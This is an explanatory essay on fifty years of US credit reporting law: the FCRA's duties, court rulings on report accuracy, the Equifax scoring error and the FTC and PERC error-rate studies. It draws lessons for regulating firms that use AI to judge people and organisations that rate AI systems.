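# What Fifty Years of Credit Bureau Regulation Teach About Regulating AI Evaluators

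## What is a credit bureau, and what does the law ask of it?

A credit bureau is a company that collects records of how people borrow and repay, keeps a file on each person, and sells reports from those files. Equifax, Experian and TransUnion dominate the US market. Lenders consult their reports before granting a mortgage or a credit card, and landlords, insurers and employers buy reports too. Since 1970 the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) has governed who may see a report, how carefully a bureau must compile it, and what the bureau must do when a person says that an entry is wrong. The Act also covers firms that screen tenants or run background checks on job applicants. The Act's term for all of these companies, including credit bureaus, is "consumer reporting agency".

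The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the federal agency that now writes the rules for this industry. Its report *Key Dimensions and Processes in the U.S. Credit Reporting System* (2012) describes three companies that each held files on more than 200 million adults. About 10,000 businesses sent them data on over 1.3 billion accounts a month, and the ten largest supplied more than half of the accounts on file. Americans opened some 113 million credit cards, car loans, mortgages and similar accounts in 2011, and lenders used bureau data in approving the vast majority of them.

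### One loan, four parties

Suppose a woman borrows 18,000 dollars from a credit union to buy a car. Under the FCRA, she is the consumer, and the credit union becomes a furnisher if it reports her loan to a bureau. The Congressional Research Service's *Consumer and Credit Reporting, Scoring, and Related Policy Issues* (2024) states that furnishing is voluntary and that a lender may report to only one bureau, or report missed payments but not punctual ones.

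Suppose the credit union does report. Every month it sends an electronic file in a standard industry format called Metro 2. Her entry lists the type of loan, the amount, the balance, the date she opened the account and whether she has paid on time. It omits the interest rate, and her credit file doesn't include her income or savings.

The bureau then has to work out whose loan this is, a step the CFPB calls matching and treats as central to a bureau's work. The bureau compares the name, address, date of birth and Social Security number on the incoming record with those in its files, but has no independent register to check the result against. Matching is difficult because relatives share names and addresses, people fill in forms carelessly, and lenders mistype them. Each of the three bureaus has built its own matching system, so one can put a loan in the right file while another puts it in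 a stranger's.

Two years later the woman applies for a credit card. The card company, now the user, orders a report, which can arrive in seconds and shows the car loan alongside her other accounts, any bankruptcy, and any debt that a collection agency has reported. For an extra fee it can also get a score, a number that predicts how likely she is to default. Scoring firms use different formulas and draw on different bureaus, so she has many scores and usually cannot see the one the card company used until after the decision. If the card company accepts her, it may well start furnishing data about her itself, so the same firm is often both a user and a furnisher.

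The money runs from user to bureau. Furnishers have costs of their own, since they must register with a bureau, secure the data and put it in the required format. What they gain is a bigger pool of information about other lenders' customers, which they can consult when those customers come to them. The woman appears nowhere in this exchange except as its content. She is the subject of the product and not its customer. (The bureaus do sell credit monitoring to individuals, as a sideline.)

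A borrower cannot take her file to a more careful credit bureau. Lenders also want accurate reports, and the CFPB is right that errors lead them into bad decisions. But a lender will still buy reports that sort applicants well on the whole, even if they are wrong about a few. When an error leads the lender to reject a good borrower, she loses the loan, while the lender loses one sale among thousands. Much of the FCRA makes sense as an attempt to give the subject of a report some of the leverage that a paying customer would have.

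People do use their limited leverage by filing complaints. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), an advocacy organisation, told Congress that complaints to the CFPB about credit bureaus and similar firms rose from 978,000 in 2022 to 5.8 million in 2025. A complaint is not a proven error, and one person can file several, so the figures are a better measure of how many disputes there are than of how inaccurate the files are.

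### Why Congress acted in 1970

The first American credit bureaus, in the nineteenth century, relied on gossip. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin recounts in a lecture on the Act that they collected talk about the well-to-do, often from their servants, such as whether a household had cut back on dinners or whether its head gambled (Bellovin, in *Case Study*). Local merchants also kept lists of people who had not paid.

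Credit bureaus still gathered information by asking around well into the twentieth century. Retail Credit Company, founded in 1899 and later renamed Equifax, grew by buying smaller bureaus and sold reports to insurers and employers as well as lenders. By the 1960s, according to *The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA)*, a guide from the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center, investigators for such firms were questioning neighbours about a person's drinking, sexual orientation, unmarried partner or rumoured encounters with the police. Some investigators made up damaging details. People complained to Congress that bureaus had confused them with someone else, or had recorded a lawsuit against them but not its outcome. They had no right to see their files, so many of the people hurt by these mistakes must never have noticed them.

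Computers added to the worry because by the 1960s they let a company hold records on millions of people in one place. Representative Leonor Sullivan and Senator William Proxmire spent years pressing for a law. The FCRA, which took effect in April 1971, was the first federal law on how private businesses use personal information. It was written before the industry consolidated into three large national bureaus. In the early 1970s there were over 2,250 bureaus, most of them local or regional.

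### What the Act requires

The law's duties apply to "consumer reports", which the U.S. Code defines by their content and purpose. The content can be almost anything that bears on a person's creditworthiness, character, general reputation, personal characteristics or "mode of living". But the information must be used, expected to be used, or collected to help decide whether the person is eligible for credit, insurance, employment or something else the Act lists. A consumer reporting agency is anyone who, for a fee or as a non-profit cooperative, regularly assembles or evaluates information on consumers in order to supply such reports to third parties.

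A lender's account of its own dealings with a customer is not a consumer report, so the credit union in the example does not become a bureau by reporting the car loan. The Act may not cover a name and address on a mailing list, but may cover the same details when a landlord uses them to screen a tenant. Companies that trade in personal data have fought over that boundary for decades.

Once a report is inside the definition, six main duties apply.

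- Permissible purpose. A bureau may supply a report only for a reason on the closed list in the U.S. Code's *Permissible purposes of consumer reports*. The list includes credit, insurance, employment, a court order, the consumer's own written instructions, and a legitimate business need in a transaction that the consumer began. Users must identify themselves and certify their purpose, and the bureau must make a reasonable effort to check new ones. An employer generally needs the applicant's consent as well.

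- Reasonable procedures for accuracy. Under the U.S. Code's *Compliance procedures*, a bureau that prepares a report must follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy of the information" about the person concerned. The duty falls on the procedures. A report can be wrong without the bureau having broken the law, and courts have had to settle how much care the phrase demands. The U.S. Code's *Public record information for employment purposes* adds a stricter rule for firms that report arrests, convictions and similar records to employers: they must either notify the applicant at the time or keep "strict procedures" to ensure that the records are complete and up to date.

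- File disclosure. Anyone may ask a bureau for everything in their own file, where it came from, and who has obtained a report in the past year (two years for employers). Credit scores are outside this right. Consumers get those under separate rules.

- Reinvestigation. When a consumer disputes an entry, the bureau must investigate free of charge within 30 days, or up to 45 if the consumer sends further relevant information along the way. It has five business days to pass the dispute to the furnisher. Under the U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy* the bureau must correct or delete anything that proves inaccurate or incomplete, and also anything that it cannot verify, so on paper the benefit of the doubt goes to the consumer. The bureau may reject a dispute as frivolous, but has to give its reasons. A consumer who loses can add a short statement to the file.

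- Time limits on old negative items. Most bad marks must drop out of reports after seven years and bankruptcies after ten. Criminal convictions have no limit. The U.S. Code lifts these limits for loans and life insurance policies of 150,000 dollars or more and for jobs that pay 75,000 or more. Congress set those sums in 1996, and inflation has been widening the exemption ever since.

- Adverse action notices. This duty is the user's. A lender, insurer, landlord or employer that refuses someone, or offers worse terms, partly because of a report must say so, name the bureau, and disclose any credit score that it used. The notice must also explain the right to a free copy of the report and the right to dispute it. An employer must normally hand over a copy of the report before it acts.

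Several of these duties work in sequence, and each step depends on the consumer acting. Suppose a stranger's unpaid debt gets into the car buyer's file and the card company turns her down. The notice names the bureau to ask, the free copy of her file shows the debt, and once she disputes it the bureau has 30 days to check. She has to read the notice, send for the file, recognise the error and write in, or the entry can stay for years. EPIC points out that this process may also be too slow for a job applicant, because the employer can fill the post before the bureau finishes its check. The bureau must follow the rules on purpose, accuracy and old items, however, whether or not anyone complains.

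### How the Act has changed

The original Act bound the bureaus and almost nobody else, though users of credit reports had to give some notices. Congress first put the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, in charge of enforcement. The FTC's *40 Years of Experience with the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2011) traces the later changes to the Act.

In 1996 Congress extended the Act to furnishers. The U.S. Code now forbids them to report information they know, or have reasonable cause to believe, is inaccurate. It also requires them to correct their mistakes and investigate disputes that a bureau forwards. The same amendments introduced the 30-day limit for reinvestigations, which the Act had previously required only within "a reasonable period of time."

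In 2003 Congress entitled everyone to a free report each year from each nationwide bureau. It also ordered the FTC to study how accurate consumer reports are and to report back periodically for about a decade. The resulting studies are the best evidence available on the question.

The 2010 overhaul of financial regulation after the banking crisis created the CFPB, which took over most of the rule-writing under the FCRA and gained the power to inspect the larger bureaus. The FTC kept a share of enforcement. This arrangement is weaker in practice than in the statute. The CFPB largely suspended new rules and enforcement on credit reporting in 2025, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026), and dropped six pending matters on credit reporting and related services.

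### Two kinds of AI evaluation provider

A credit bureau is an outside party that reports on people to others, who use the reports to decide how to treat them. Companies and institutes that work with AI now play this role in two different ways, and the phrase "AI evaluation provider" covers both.

One kind of provider uses AI to judge people. For example, a software firm might record a job applicant's video interview, have a model score her answers, and sell the score to a supermarket chain that is hiring. The supermarket is the customer and the applicant, like the car buyer, is the subject. If the score is wrong, she could lose the job, perhaps without learning that a score existed.

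Providers of the other kind score, rate or certify AI systems. For example, an institute might run safety tests on a medical chatbot and publish a grade, which a hospital group reads before buying. The hospital group is the relying party, meaning whoever acts on a rating, as a lender acts on a credit report. The subject of the evaluation is a product, and the company behind it will know the grade and can dispute it. If the grade is too harsh, the company loses sales, but if it is too generous, the harm falls on patients, who are not mentioned in the rating and have no file to inspect or entry to dispute.

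So a rule that would help the job applicant may do nothing for the patient. The FCRA's fifty-year record, much of it unflattering, shows what happens when lawmakers try to make private evaluators careful. Which of its mechanisms have worked on credit bureaus, and which of those would work on companies that use AI to judge people, or on organisations that rate AI systems?

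## What does "maximum possible accuracy" mean in court?

Before 1970, a person harmed by a credit report could sue the bureau for defamation but would probably lose. Courts reasoned that merchants needed credit information and that frequent lawsuits would cut off the supply, so they held a bureau liable only if it had acted with malice. Daily's *The Standard of Care in the Credit Industry* cites a 1952 case in which an agency escaped liability even though its report had falsely suggested that a woman was an unmarried mother.

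Under the FCRA, people can sue a bureau that harms them by carelessly failing to follow reasonable procedures. The first draft of the accuracy clause covered only reports built on interviews with a person's neighbours and friends, according to the FTC's *Brief on Rehearing En Banc of Amicus Curiae Federal Trade Commission*, filed in 1999 in a case about tenant screening. Congress widened the duty to all consumer reports before it passed the Act, and has not changed the sentence since. It never defined "accuracy" or "reasonable procedures", so judges have had to. The federal appeals courts, known as circuits, don't all agree, and each binds only its own region.

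### What the consumer has to prove

If the car buyer was refused the credit card because a stranger's unpaid debt was in her file, she could sue the bureau for negligence. She would have to prove that the report was inaccurate, that the inaccuracy resulted from the bureau's failure to follow reasonable procedures, that she suffered an injury such as a refused card or a more expensive loan, and that the report caused the injury.

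Because the law requires reasonable procedures, a wrong report is not enough to win a case. Courts usually ask what "a reasonably prudent person" would have done, as the Eastern District of Texas did in *Lawson v. Carco Group, Inc* (2025). In Podell, a 1997 case cited in the Second Circuit's *Sessa v. Trans Union, LLC* (2023), the bureau had reported inaccurate information but won because its procedures were reasonable. So if a lender mistyped a digit and sensible checks failed to catch the stranger's debt, the car buyer has no claim under this clause, even though her report is wrong and she lost a card. She can still dispute the entry.

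Causation is awkward when three bureaus hold files on the same person. FindLaw carries a Fifth Circuit ruling in which a borrower named Barron had sued more than one bureau over a refused loan. The only evidence of a report was the refusal letter, which mentioned TransUnion, and TransUnion had already settled. The claims against the others failed because nothing showed that they had prepared a report at all. (A consumer who proves a wilful violation can claim a fixed sum without proving the amount of her loss, although the Supreme Court has narrowed who may bring such claims in federal court.)

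Judges usually leave it to a jury to decide whether a bureau's procedures were reasonable, but they can often decide whether a report was accurate from the written filings. A bureau that wants to avoid a trial therefore does better to argue that its report was accurate. This is probably why more of the case law is about what "accuracy" means than about what procedures a careful bureau follows.

### True but misleading

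In 1984, Daily found that courts uniformly rejected claims by consumers whose reports were damaging but "technically accurate". In one case, a bank had refused a man a loan because a report said he had been involved in litigation, and the court rejected his claim because the statement was true.

The appeals court in Washington, D.C. broke with this approach the same year, in Koropoulos v. Credit Bureau. The Koropouloses had fallen behind on a loan, and the bank wrote it off as a bad debt before they paid it in full. Their report showed a zero balance next to the code for a bad debt, which might well have led a lender to think they never paid. The court held that factually correct information can still break the law if it misleads readers, and sent the case back for a decision on whether this report did.

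Several circuits now consider a report inaccurate if it is plainly wrong, or if it is misleading enough that one would expect it to hurt the consumer. When O'Brien (2008) surveyed the cases in *Minimizing the Risk of the Undeserved Scarlet Letter*, some courts still held the older view that technical accuracy was enough.

Consumers have had less success suing over what a report leaves out. In Hammer v. Equifax, a 2020 Fifth Circuit case, a man complained that bureaus had deleted a favorable account. Privacy World (2020) reports that the court refused to treat an incomplete report as automatically inaccurate. An omission makes a report inaccurate only if it makes the rest of the report misleading, and leaving out one good account does not do that.

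### "Possible" matches

Deborah Wilson applied for an apartment in Minnesota in February 1996. The landlord bought a $15 report on her from a tenant-screening firm, Rental Research Services. It listed twelve "possible" eviction cases against people called Debra or Deborah Wilson, all from the Minneapolis and St Paul courts within a three-year period. Two of the cases had started on the same day in different counties. The firm warned the landlord, in capital letters, that it had matched the records on name alone and that they needed checking. The landlord turned her down. She told the firm that ten of the twelve cases were not hers, and a week later it gave her a corrected report with two.

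The trial judge dismissed Wilson's claim because the firm had copied the court records correctly and had said that they might not be hers. The Eighth Circuit disagreed by two votes to one in *Wilson v. Rental Research Services, Inc* (1999). The majority held that the Act requires accuracy about the individual, and that a firm cannot avoid this duty by warning that its report might be about somebody else. They added that the warning was useless to Wilson because only one or two per cent of local apartments were vacant, so a landlord who saw a "possible" eviction could pick the next applicant without checking.

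In July 1999, six months after that opinion, the Eighth Circuit vacated it and agreed to rehear the case with all its judges. The FTC filed a brief supporting Wilson, arguing that matching by name alone makes errors inevitable for anyone who shares a name with a tenant whom a landlord has taken to court. In March 2000 the judges split five to five, according to the Eighth Circuit's *Wilson v. Rental Research Services, Inc* (2000). A tie leaves the trial judge's decision in place and sets no precedent, so Wilson lost. The 1999 opinion makes good arguments, but courts don't have to follow it because it was vacated.

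A consumer did win on this point in Cortez v. Trans Union, which the Third Circuit decided in 2010. Sandra Cortez was trying to buy a car when the dealer saw an alert on her credit report. Her name resembled that of Sandra Cortes Quintero, a Colombian woman about 27 years younger who was on the Treasury Department's list of people with whom Americans may not do business. Trans Union had Cortez's date of birth but had compared only the names. A jury found that the company had broken the law, and the appeals court upheld that finding. The same kind of alert led to the Ramirez case, which the Supreme Court decided in 2021.

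### How much checking is reasonable?

The Wilson panel also took its test for procedures from Koropoulos. A court weighs how misleading the information could be against how hard and expensive it would have been for the bureau to get something better. Rental Research argued that checking eviction records would be impossible or too expensive. But for another $14 it sold landlords a report that it said contained only confirmed information, and it had sorted out Wilson's record within a week of her complaint.

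The balance favors the bureau when errors are isolated. The Wilson court contrasted her case with Henson v. CSC Credit Services (1994), in which a court clerk had recorded a money judgment that no judge had entered, and the bureau copied the mistake. The Seventh Circuit held that the bureau was not liable. Official court records rarely contain that kind of error, so checking every one would be expensive and would catch few mistakes.

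The same court took this further in *Sarver v. Experian* (2004). A bank had refused Lloyd Sarver credit because his report linked some of his accounts to a bankruptcy, though he had never been bankrupt. He argued that Experian should have noticed that those entries did not fit the rest of his file. The court observed that the company processed more than 50 million updates a day. It held that Experian did not have to investigate each oddity in each file unless it had reason to know that the lender supplying the data was unreliable. The Tenth Circuit later stated a rule in *Wright* (2015), which the Second Circuit quoted in *Mader v. Experian* (2023). A bureau must check what a lender sends when the information conflicts with the bureau's own records, is wrong on its face, or comes from an unreliable source.

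These rulings are easier to reconcile than they look. Rental Research and Trans Union had each chosen a matching rule that was bound to go wrong for people with common names, and each could have changed it once for everybody. Sarver wanted a person to check individual entries, which costs money every time. The weak point in the court's reasoning in that case is that it assumed errors were rare without having measured error rates. A bureau that never checks entries is also unlikely to learn that a lender is unreliable unless enough people complain. The CFPB and the FTC argued in their joint *Sessa* brief, summarised in the CFPB's *Sessa v. Trans Union, LLC*, that relying on a lender is not enough to make a bureau's procedures reasonable.

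### Errors that turn on a legal question

Gia Sessa leased a Subaru Forester in 2018, with an option to buy it at the end of the lease for $19,444. The credit union that took over the lease reported that price to Trans Union as a final payment she owed, and Trans Union listed it as a debt. She sued without disputing the entry first. Trans Union argued that it had reported exactly what the credit union sent, and that whether she owed the money was a question about a contract.

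The trial judge agreed, and ruled that a bureau is liable only when its report fails to match what the lender supplied. That would have reduced the accuracy clause to a ban on copying errors. The Second Circuit rejected this rule in July 2023. It held that an entry can be inaccurate under the clause if the disputed information is "objectively and readily verifiable", whether or not the dispute involves a legal question. Anyone who read the lease could see that Sessa owed no such payment, and Trans Union's lawyer conceded this in court. Sessa had not yet won, because the case went back to the trial court to consider for the first time whether Trans Union's procedures were reasonable.

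The test comes from Mader, which the same court had decided six months earlier in the bureau's favour. Michael Mader borrowed 18,000 dollars to study at a seminary and then went bankrupt. The bankruptcy court released him from "all dischargeable debts" without saying whether the loan was one of them. That depended on how the lender had funded its loan programme and on the meaning of "program" in the bankruptcy code, which judges disagreed about, so Experian could not simply look up the answer. The court added that bureaus must sometimes apply settled law to plain facts, as when a bankruptcy has clearly wiped out a particular debt.

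A July 2026 Seventh Circuit ruling shows how broad the exception is. The plaintiff had handed her house over to the lender in 2016 and completed a bankruptcy in 2018. Her credit report showed both events, but it also listed a mortgage balance of $145,952 with a last payment due in 2055. According to the law firm Orrick's *Seventh Circuit affirms dismissal of FCRA claim over reported mortgage debt* (2026), the court found no factual inaccuracy, because the bankruptcy order did not mention the mortgage and determining the order's effect on it required legal analysis. The court left open future claims based on unambiguous documents.

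In *Reyes v. Equifax Information Services, L.L.C.* (2025), the Fifth Circuit applied the idea to disputes. Mary Reyes said that more than $2,500 of charges on her Citibank card were fraudulent. Citibank insisted that they were valid because someone had made them with the card's chip. She stopped paying, Citibank reported the debt, and a lender later refused her a home improvement loan. Reyes had dropped her claim under the accuracy clause by the time of the appeal, so the court ruled only on whether Equifax had handled her dispute properly.

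Her best argument was that a bureau must delete whatever it "cannot verify", and Equifax had no way of knowing whether she owed the money. The court disagreed. It held that the duty to delete arises only when an alleged error is objectively verifiable, and that a bureau cannot settle a dispute between a customer and her bank as a tribunal could. Otherwise any borrower could clear a bad debt from her file by contesting it. That is a real problem, but under the court's rule the bank's version stays on the report for as long as the dispute lasts, and the delay harms the borrower. She can add a note of the dispute to the file, pursue the bank, or go to court.

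The two sides read Sessa differently. The bureaus' trade association, CDIA, had argued that no bureau should have to act as a tribunal. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, says the ruling confirms that errors requiring legal analysis don't count, which goes further than the court did. The CFPB and the FTC had asked for no exception at all because, they said, nobody can reliably separate legal errors from factual ones. Their argument has merit because whether a person owes a debt is always partly a legal question, and in Sessa the judges of two courts disagreed about which kind of error was involved.

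### The Equifax coding error

These cases all concern entries in a file. In the spring of 2022, however, a coding error at Equifax changed some of the credit scores it was sending to lenders. The error, which court papers call the "OMS Issue", also changed some "attributes", figures that a bureau calculates from a file, such as the age of someone's oldest account. According to the lawsuit, the error lasted from 17 March to 8 April 2022. Equifax says it fixed the error on 6 April.

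Equifax began disclosing the errors in May, and its chief executive, Mark Begor, mentioned the problem at an investor conference in June. The wider public learned of it on 2 August, when the Wall Street Journal reported that Equifax had supplied wrong scores for millions of people applying for loans. The company replied that the vast majority of scores had not shifted and that only a small number of people might have received a different credit decision (Fortune, 2022). It said that fewer than 300,000 people's scores had moved by 25 points or more (Edwards, 2022). It also denied that the error had affected the information in credit reports.

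That denial didn't help the people concerned. Their files could be correct while the lender saw a wrong score. A borrower who requested her file in April would have found nothing to dispute, because bureaus leave scores out of what they disclose. Even if a lender's refusal notice gave her the score, she couldn't tell that a bug had lowered it, because only Equifax could rerun the calculation.

The first class action came the day after the newspaper report. The plaintiffs argued that Equifax had broken the accuracy clause, and their lawyers say that some scores were more than 20 points too low. After four years of litigation, the two sides settled for 100 million dollars, and a federal judge in Atlanta provisionally approved the settlement on 17 August 2026. According to Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026), it covers about four million people.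 Legal fees and costs come out of the fund first, people who file valid claims share the rest equally, and Equifax gets none of it back. Split among the whole class, the fund would pay 25 dollars each before fees, but claimants will get more if, as usual, many people never file.

The plaintiffs' lawyers call it the largest class settlement ever reached under the FCRA. The judge will hold a final hearing on 22 January 2027. According to Kiplinger, Equifax denies wrongdoing, and the deal is not an admission of liability.

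Because the case settled, it does not establish that the accuracy clause covers scores, but it does show how such a claim can work. It is hard to define accuracy for a prediction, and nobody can say what a person's "true" score is. The plaintiffs avoided that problem by comparing the score Equifax sent with the score the same formula would have produced without the bug. That difference is about as objective and verifiable as anything in this field. The method works when software departs from its own design, but it would not help someone who claimed that the formula itself was bad.

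### Does the standard ask for too much?

In *"Maximum Possible Accuracy" in Credit Reports*, Hynes (2017) asks why the law should reduce credit report errors, a goal that almost everyone who writes about them takes for granted. His answer is more awkward for reformers than it first appears.

He imagines a hundred people who each borrow 100 dollars from competing lenders, who charge just enough to break even. Eighty always repay. The other twenty each have a one-in-five chance of repaying nothing. If lenders can tell the groups apart, the safe borrowers promise to repay 100 dollars and the risky ones 125, which brings in 100 on average. Now suppose errors in credit reports put nine safe borrowers in the risky group. That group of 29 repays more often on average, so competition lowers its promised repayment to 116 dollars. The nine misclassified borrowers each pay 16 dollars too much, or 144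 in all. The twenty risky borrowers each promise 9 dollars less and repay four times in five, so together they gain 144 on average. In this simple model, the errors move money between borrowers without changing the total.

Hynes thinks the real world is more complicated. Victims spend time and money correcting mistakes, and may give up on loans that were worth having. Risky borrowers may get loans they would have been better off without. But he claims that society loses less than the victims do, so a law that charged bureaus for all of the victims' losses would charge too much.

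It could also make bureaus too cautious about adding debts to files, since they may be liable for adding a false debt but almost never for leaving out a true one. According to Hynes, bureaus will often accept a record that matches a file on two out of four identifiers: name, Social Security number, date of birth and account number. If the law required more matches, fewer debts would be added to strangers' files, but more real debts would be missing from files altogether. Hynes thinks a bureau interested only in predicting defaults would probably choose its matching rule better than a regulator would.

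Hynes does justify the accuracy duty, on grounds of fairness. A debt missing from a file costs all the other borrowers a little, while a false debt costs one person a lot. Most people, if they didn't know whose file would contain the mistake, might accept slightly more expensive loans to avoid that risk. Hynes gives an example in which lenders can pay for better reports. With error-prone reports, a safe borrower has a 90 per cent chance of a loan worth 10 dollars to her, so she gains 9 dollars on average. With perfect reports she gains 8.95 for certain, because the lender passes on the cost of the reports. A cautious person would choose the certain gain, even though it is five cents lower on average. Hynes also defends negligence over strict liability, under which a bureau would pay for every error however careful it had been. Under negligence, if courts set the right level of care and a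 bureau meets it, the bureau owes nothing and has no reason to leave true debts out.

*Big Data Big Errors* (2021), by the consumer advocates at Protect Borrowers, argues that the Act gives neither bureaus nor lenders enough reason to look for widespread errors and stops states from offering stronger remedies. Some reformers want strict liability. Others have backed bills that would require the CFPB to specify the procedures a bureau must follow, so that a bureau could no longer wait for a jury to find that matching on names alone is careless.

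Hynes's calculations are a good reason not to treat the sum of victims' losses as the cost of bad reports. Even in Wilson's case, somebody else presumably got the apartment. But nobody gained from the time she spent clearing her name, and the Act's stated purpose is reporting that is "fair and equitable to the consumer", rather than the most efficient lending possible. By that standard, the advocates have the stronger argument about matching rules, and Hynes's own case for fairness supports them.

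The two sides partly agree about omissions. O'Brien wants Congress to amend the clause to require completeness as well as accuracy, mainly because an incomplete report can make someone look unfairly bad. Hynes complains that the law gives too little weight to missing information, mainly because lenders need that information. A completeness duty would address part of both complaints. It would also require bureaus to look for debts that consumers are happy to have left out.

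## How accurate are credit reports?

Lloyd Sarver lost his case in 2004, when the Act had been in force for 33 years. At that time, published estimates of how often credit reports were wrong ranged from 0.24 per cent to 79 per cent.

The low figure came from a 1992 study that the bureaus' trade association commissioned from the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. Of the people refused credit, 8 per cent asked for their report, and 3 per cent of those got the refusal reversed, which is 0.24 per cent of everyone refused. The study treated anyone who didn't ask for a report as having no errors. The high figure came from U.S. PIRG, a consumer group, which asked people to check their own reports and counted all mistakes, even trivial ones. The Federal Trade Commission's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2012) includes both estimates, along with the objections that Congress's auditors raised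 to such methods in 2003. The surveys did not use representative samples, and a count of disputes misses errors that people don't notice.

The accuracy study that Congress ordered later in 2003 took the FTC nine years.

### How the FTC measured errors

There is no master copy to check a credit report against. The borrower knows whether an account is hers, the lender has the payment records, and the bureau has the file. The FTC planned to bring all three together. An expert would help borrowers look for errors, the borrowers would dispute any they found, and the FTC would count an error as confirmed if the bureau changed the entry.

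The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ran two small pilot studies first. In the first, seven of the 30 participants said they would file a dispute, but only two took any action. In the second, described in the FTC's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2008), researchers wrote the dispute letters and supplied stamped envelopes. Of the 4,232 people invited, 128 took part, and seven of them (5.5 per cent) had confirmed errors of a kind that could affect their credit. The FTC drew no national conclusions from the pilots, partly because both had too few people with low credit scores, who tend to have more errors.

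For the national study, the three bureaus drew a random sample of about 200,000 people from their own files. The FTC invited 28,549 of them. It invited extra people with low scores, who reply less often, and offered those with below-average scores $75 instead of $25. Only 3.9 per cent of those it reached took part. That left 1,001 people with usable interviews, who reviewed 2,968 reports.

Each participant reviewed the reports by phone with a study associate, who cleared up misunderstandings and identified "potentially material" errors. These were alleged mistakes in the kinds of information used to calculate a credit score, such as late payments, balances, debts in collection and accounts belonging to someone else. A misspelled name didn't qualify. The associate drafted the dispute letters, the participant mailed them, and the team waited at least eight weeks before ordering the reports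 again.

FICO, the company behind the most widely used credit scores, then calculated how much each error had affected the score. It kept a frozen copy of the original report, changed only the disputed entries, and recalculated the score, so that later changes to the report, such as a new card balance or an old debt dropping off, could not distort the comparison.

### 26, 21, 13 and 5 per cent

People have quoted several of the study's results as "the" error rate, but they count different things.

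The 26 per cent figure is based on allegations by 262 people who believed that at least one of their reports had a potentially material error and set out to dispute it. After the disputes, a bureau changed at least one report for 206 people, or 21 per cent of all participants. These changes affected a credit score for 129 people, or 13 per cent of participants, and for more than half of them the largest change was under 20 points.

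Fifty-two people, or 5.2 per cent, gained enough points to move into a better risk tier for car loans. According to FICO's figures for May 2012, interest on a five-year car loan might be as low as 3.7 per cent for someone with a score of 720 or more, and as high as 17.3 per cent for someone between 500 and 589. Mithal, an FTC official, told a Senate subcommittee in 2013 that one participant in 20 had an error that had probably made credit more expensive.

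The reliability of these figures depends on what counts as a "confirmed" error. If a lender doesn't answer a dispute in time, the bureau has to change or delete the entry even if it was right, which would push the count up. If the lender insists on a wrong entry, the study records no error, which would push the count down. In a later survey, most of the people with unresolved disputes still thought their reports were wrong. Participants disputed 177 items with all three bureaus, and the bureaus handled the same item differently in 30.5 per cent of those cases. If every allegation had been correct, 11.6 per cent of the reports would have gained points, instead of the 6.6 per cent that did.

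The study also had little chance of finding errors in people's favor. Participants mostly disputed negative entries, and the associates warned them that some disputes could lower their scores. Only 16 reports lost points. These numbers therefore leave out almost all of the missing debts that worry Hynes.

The response rate is another possible source of bias. People who suspected a mistake may have been keener to take part, which would make errors look too common. But participants were also younger and much better educated than the country as a whole, and younger people and better-educated people had fewer errors, which would make errors look too rare. The FTC found that participants and the people who had ignored its letters were alike on most of the credit data, so it expected any bias to be modest. That seems fair, though the comparison can't show whether people worried about errors were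 more likely to sign up.

### The industry's one per cent

In May 2011, while the FTC's contractors were still collecting data, the Policy and Economic Research Council (PERC), a research group in North Carolina, published a far more favorable result. PERC (2011) reported that less than one per cent of credit reports had errors that could hurt the consumer. The bureaus' trade association, CDIA, paid for the study.

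PERC used a method similar to the FTC's and drew on the FTC's pilot studies. It had 2,338 people review 3,876 credit reports and dispute what looked wrong. After the disputes, the credit scores for 0.93 per cent of the reports had risen by 25 points or more, and 0.50 per cent of the reports had moved into a better risk tier.

Much of the gap between PERC's half a per cent and the FTC's 5 per cent exists because PERC counted reports and the FTC counted people. Most of PERC's participants looked at only one report, while nearly all of the FTC's looked at three. If one person has an error in one of three reports, 100 per cent of people have an error but only a third of reports do. When the FTC counted reports, its rate fell from 5.2 per cent to 2.2 per cent.

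People who write about these studies keep mixing up the units. American Banker's *Credit Report Errors Are Rare, Industry-Funded Study Says* gave the 0.93 per cent as a share of consumers. PERC's own researchers, Turner, Varghese and colleagues (2013), warn policymakers against this mistake in *Comparing FTC and PERC Studies on Measuring the Accuracy*, but their abstract gives the FTC's 2.2 per cent of reports as 2.2 per cent of participants.

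With reports as the unit in both studies, the results look like this:

| Share of all reports reviewed | FTC study | PERC study | PERC, adjusted for people who did not dispute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score rose at all | 6.6% | 3.1% | 6.4% |
| Score rose by 25 points or more | 2.0% | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| Moved to a better risk tier | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.2% |

The FTC's figures are still two to four times higher than PERC's unadjusted ones, partly because the studies used different scoring formulas and tiers. PERC also recruited from a market research panel that matched the census on traits such as age and income but had too many people with good credit. About 53 per cent of PERC's participants scored above 800 on VantageScore, a rival to FICO's score, compared with about 42 per cent of people with credit files.

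The help people received probably mattered too. PERC's participants worked alone from a written guide, and only about two-thirds of those who found a possible error confirmed disputing it. In the FTC study, where the letters arrived ready to sign, 91 per cent confirmed posting them. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that PERC's non-disputers would have had the same success as those who disputed. This assumption is generous, because most non-disputers told PERC that the error was too small to bother with or that they weren't sure it was an error.

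CDIA calls the PERC study independent, and its measurements are close enough to the FTC's that there is no sign the funding distorted them. The funding may have influenced the framing, though. PERC found a possible inaccuracy in 19 per cent of reports but built its headline on the smallest numbers it had. Turner and colleagues argue that large errors are the ones that matter and that the broader rates mislead the public. They have a point about misspelled names, but a lender's cut-off can fall anywhere, so a ten-point error can lead a lender to refuse someone a loan.

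### One per cent of items, a quarter of people

If every credit file has 30 items, and each item independently has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that a file has no errors is 0.99^30, or about 74 per cent. A bureau could then truthfully say that 99 per cent of items are correct, while a consumer group could truthfully say that about 26 per cent of people have at least one error in their file.

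The numbers are invented, and the match with the FTC's 26 per cent is a coincidence. The FTC could not publish an error rate per item because it had no count of all the items on the reports, but its averages allow a rough estimate. Participants' reports listed 19 or 20 accounts each on average, or about 58,000 in all, and the bureaus changed 395 account entries after disputes, about 0.7 per cent. The rate was much higher for debts in collection. Reports listed a little over one each on average, or about 3,300 in all, and the bureaus changed 267 of them, about 8 per cent.

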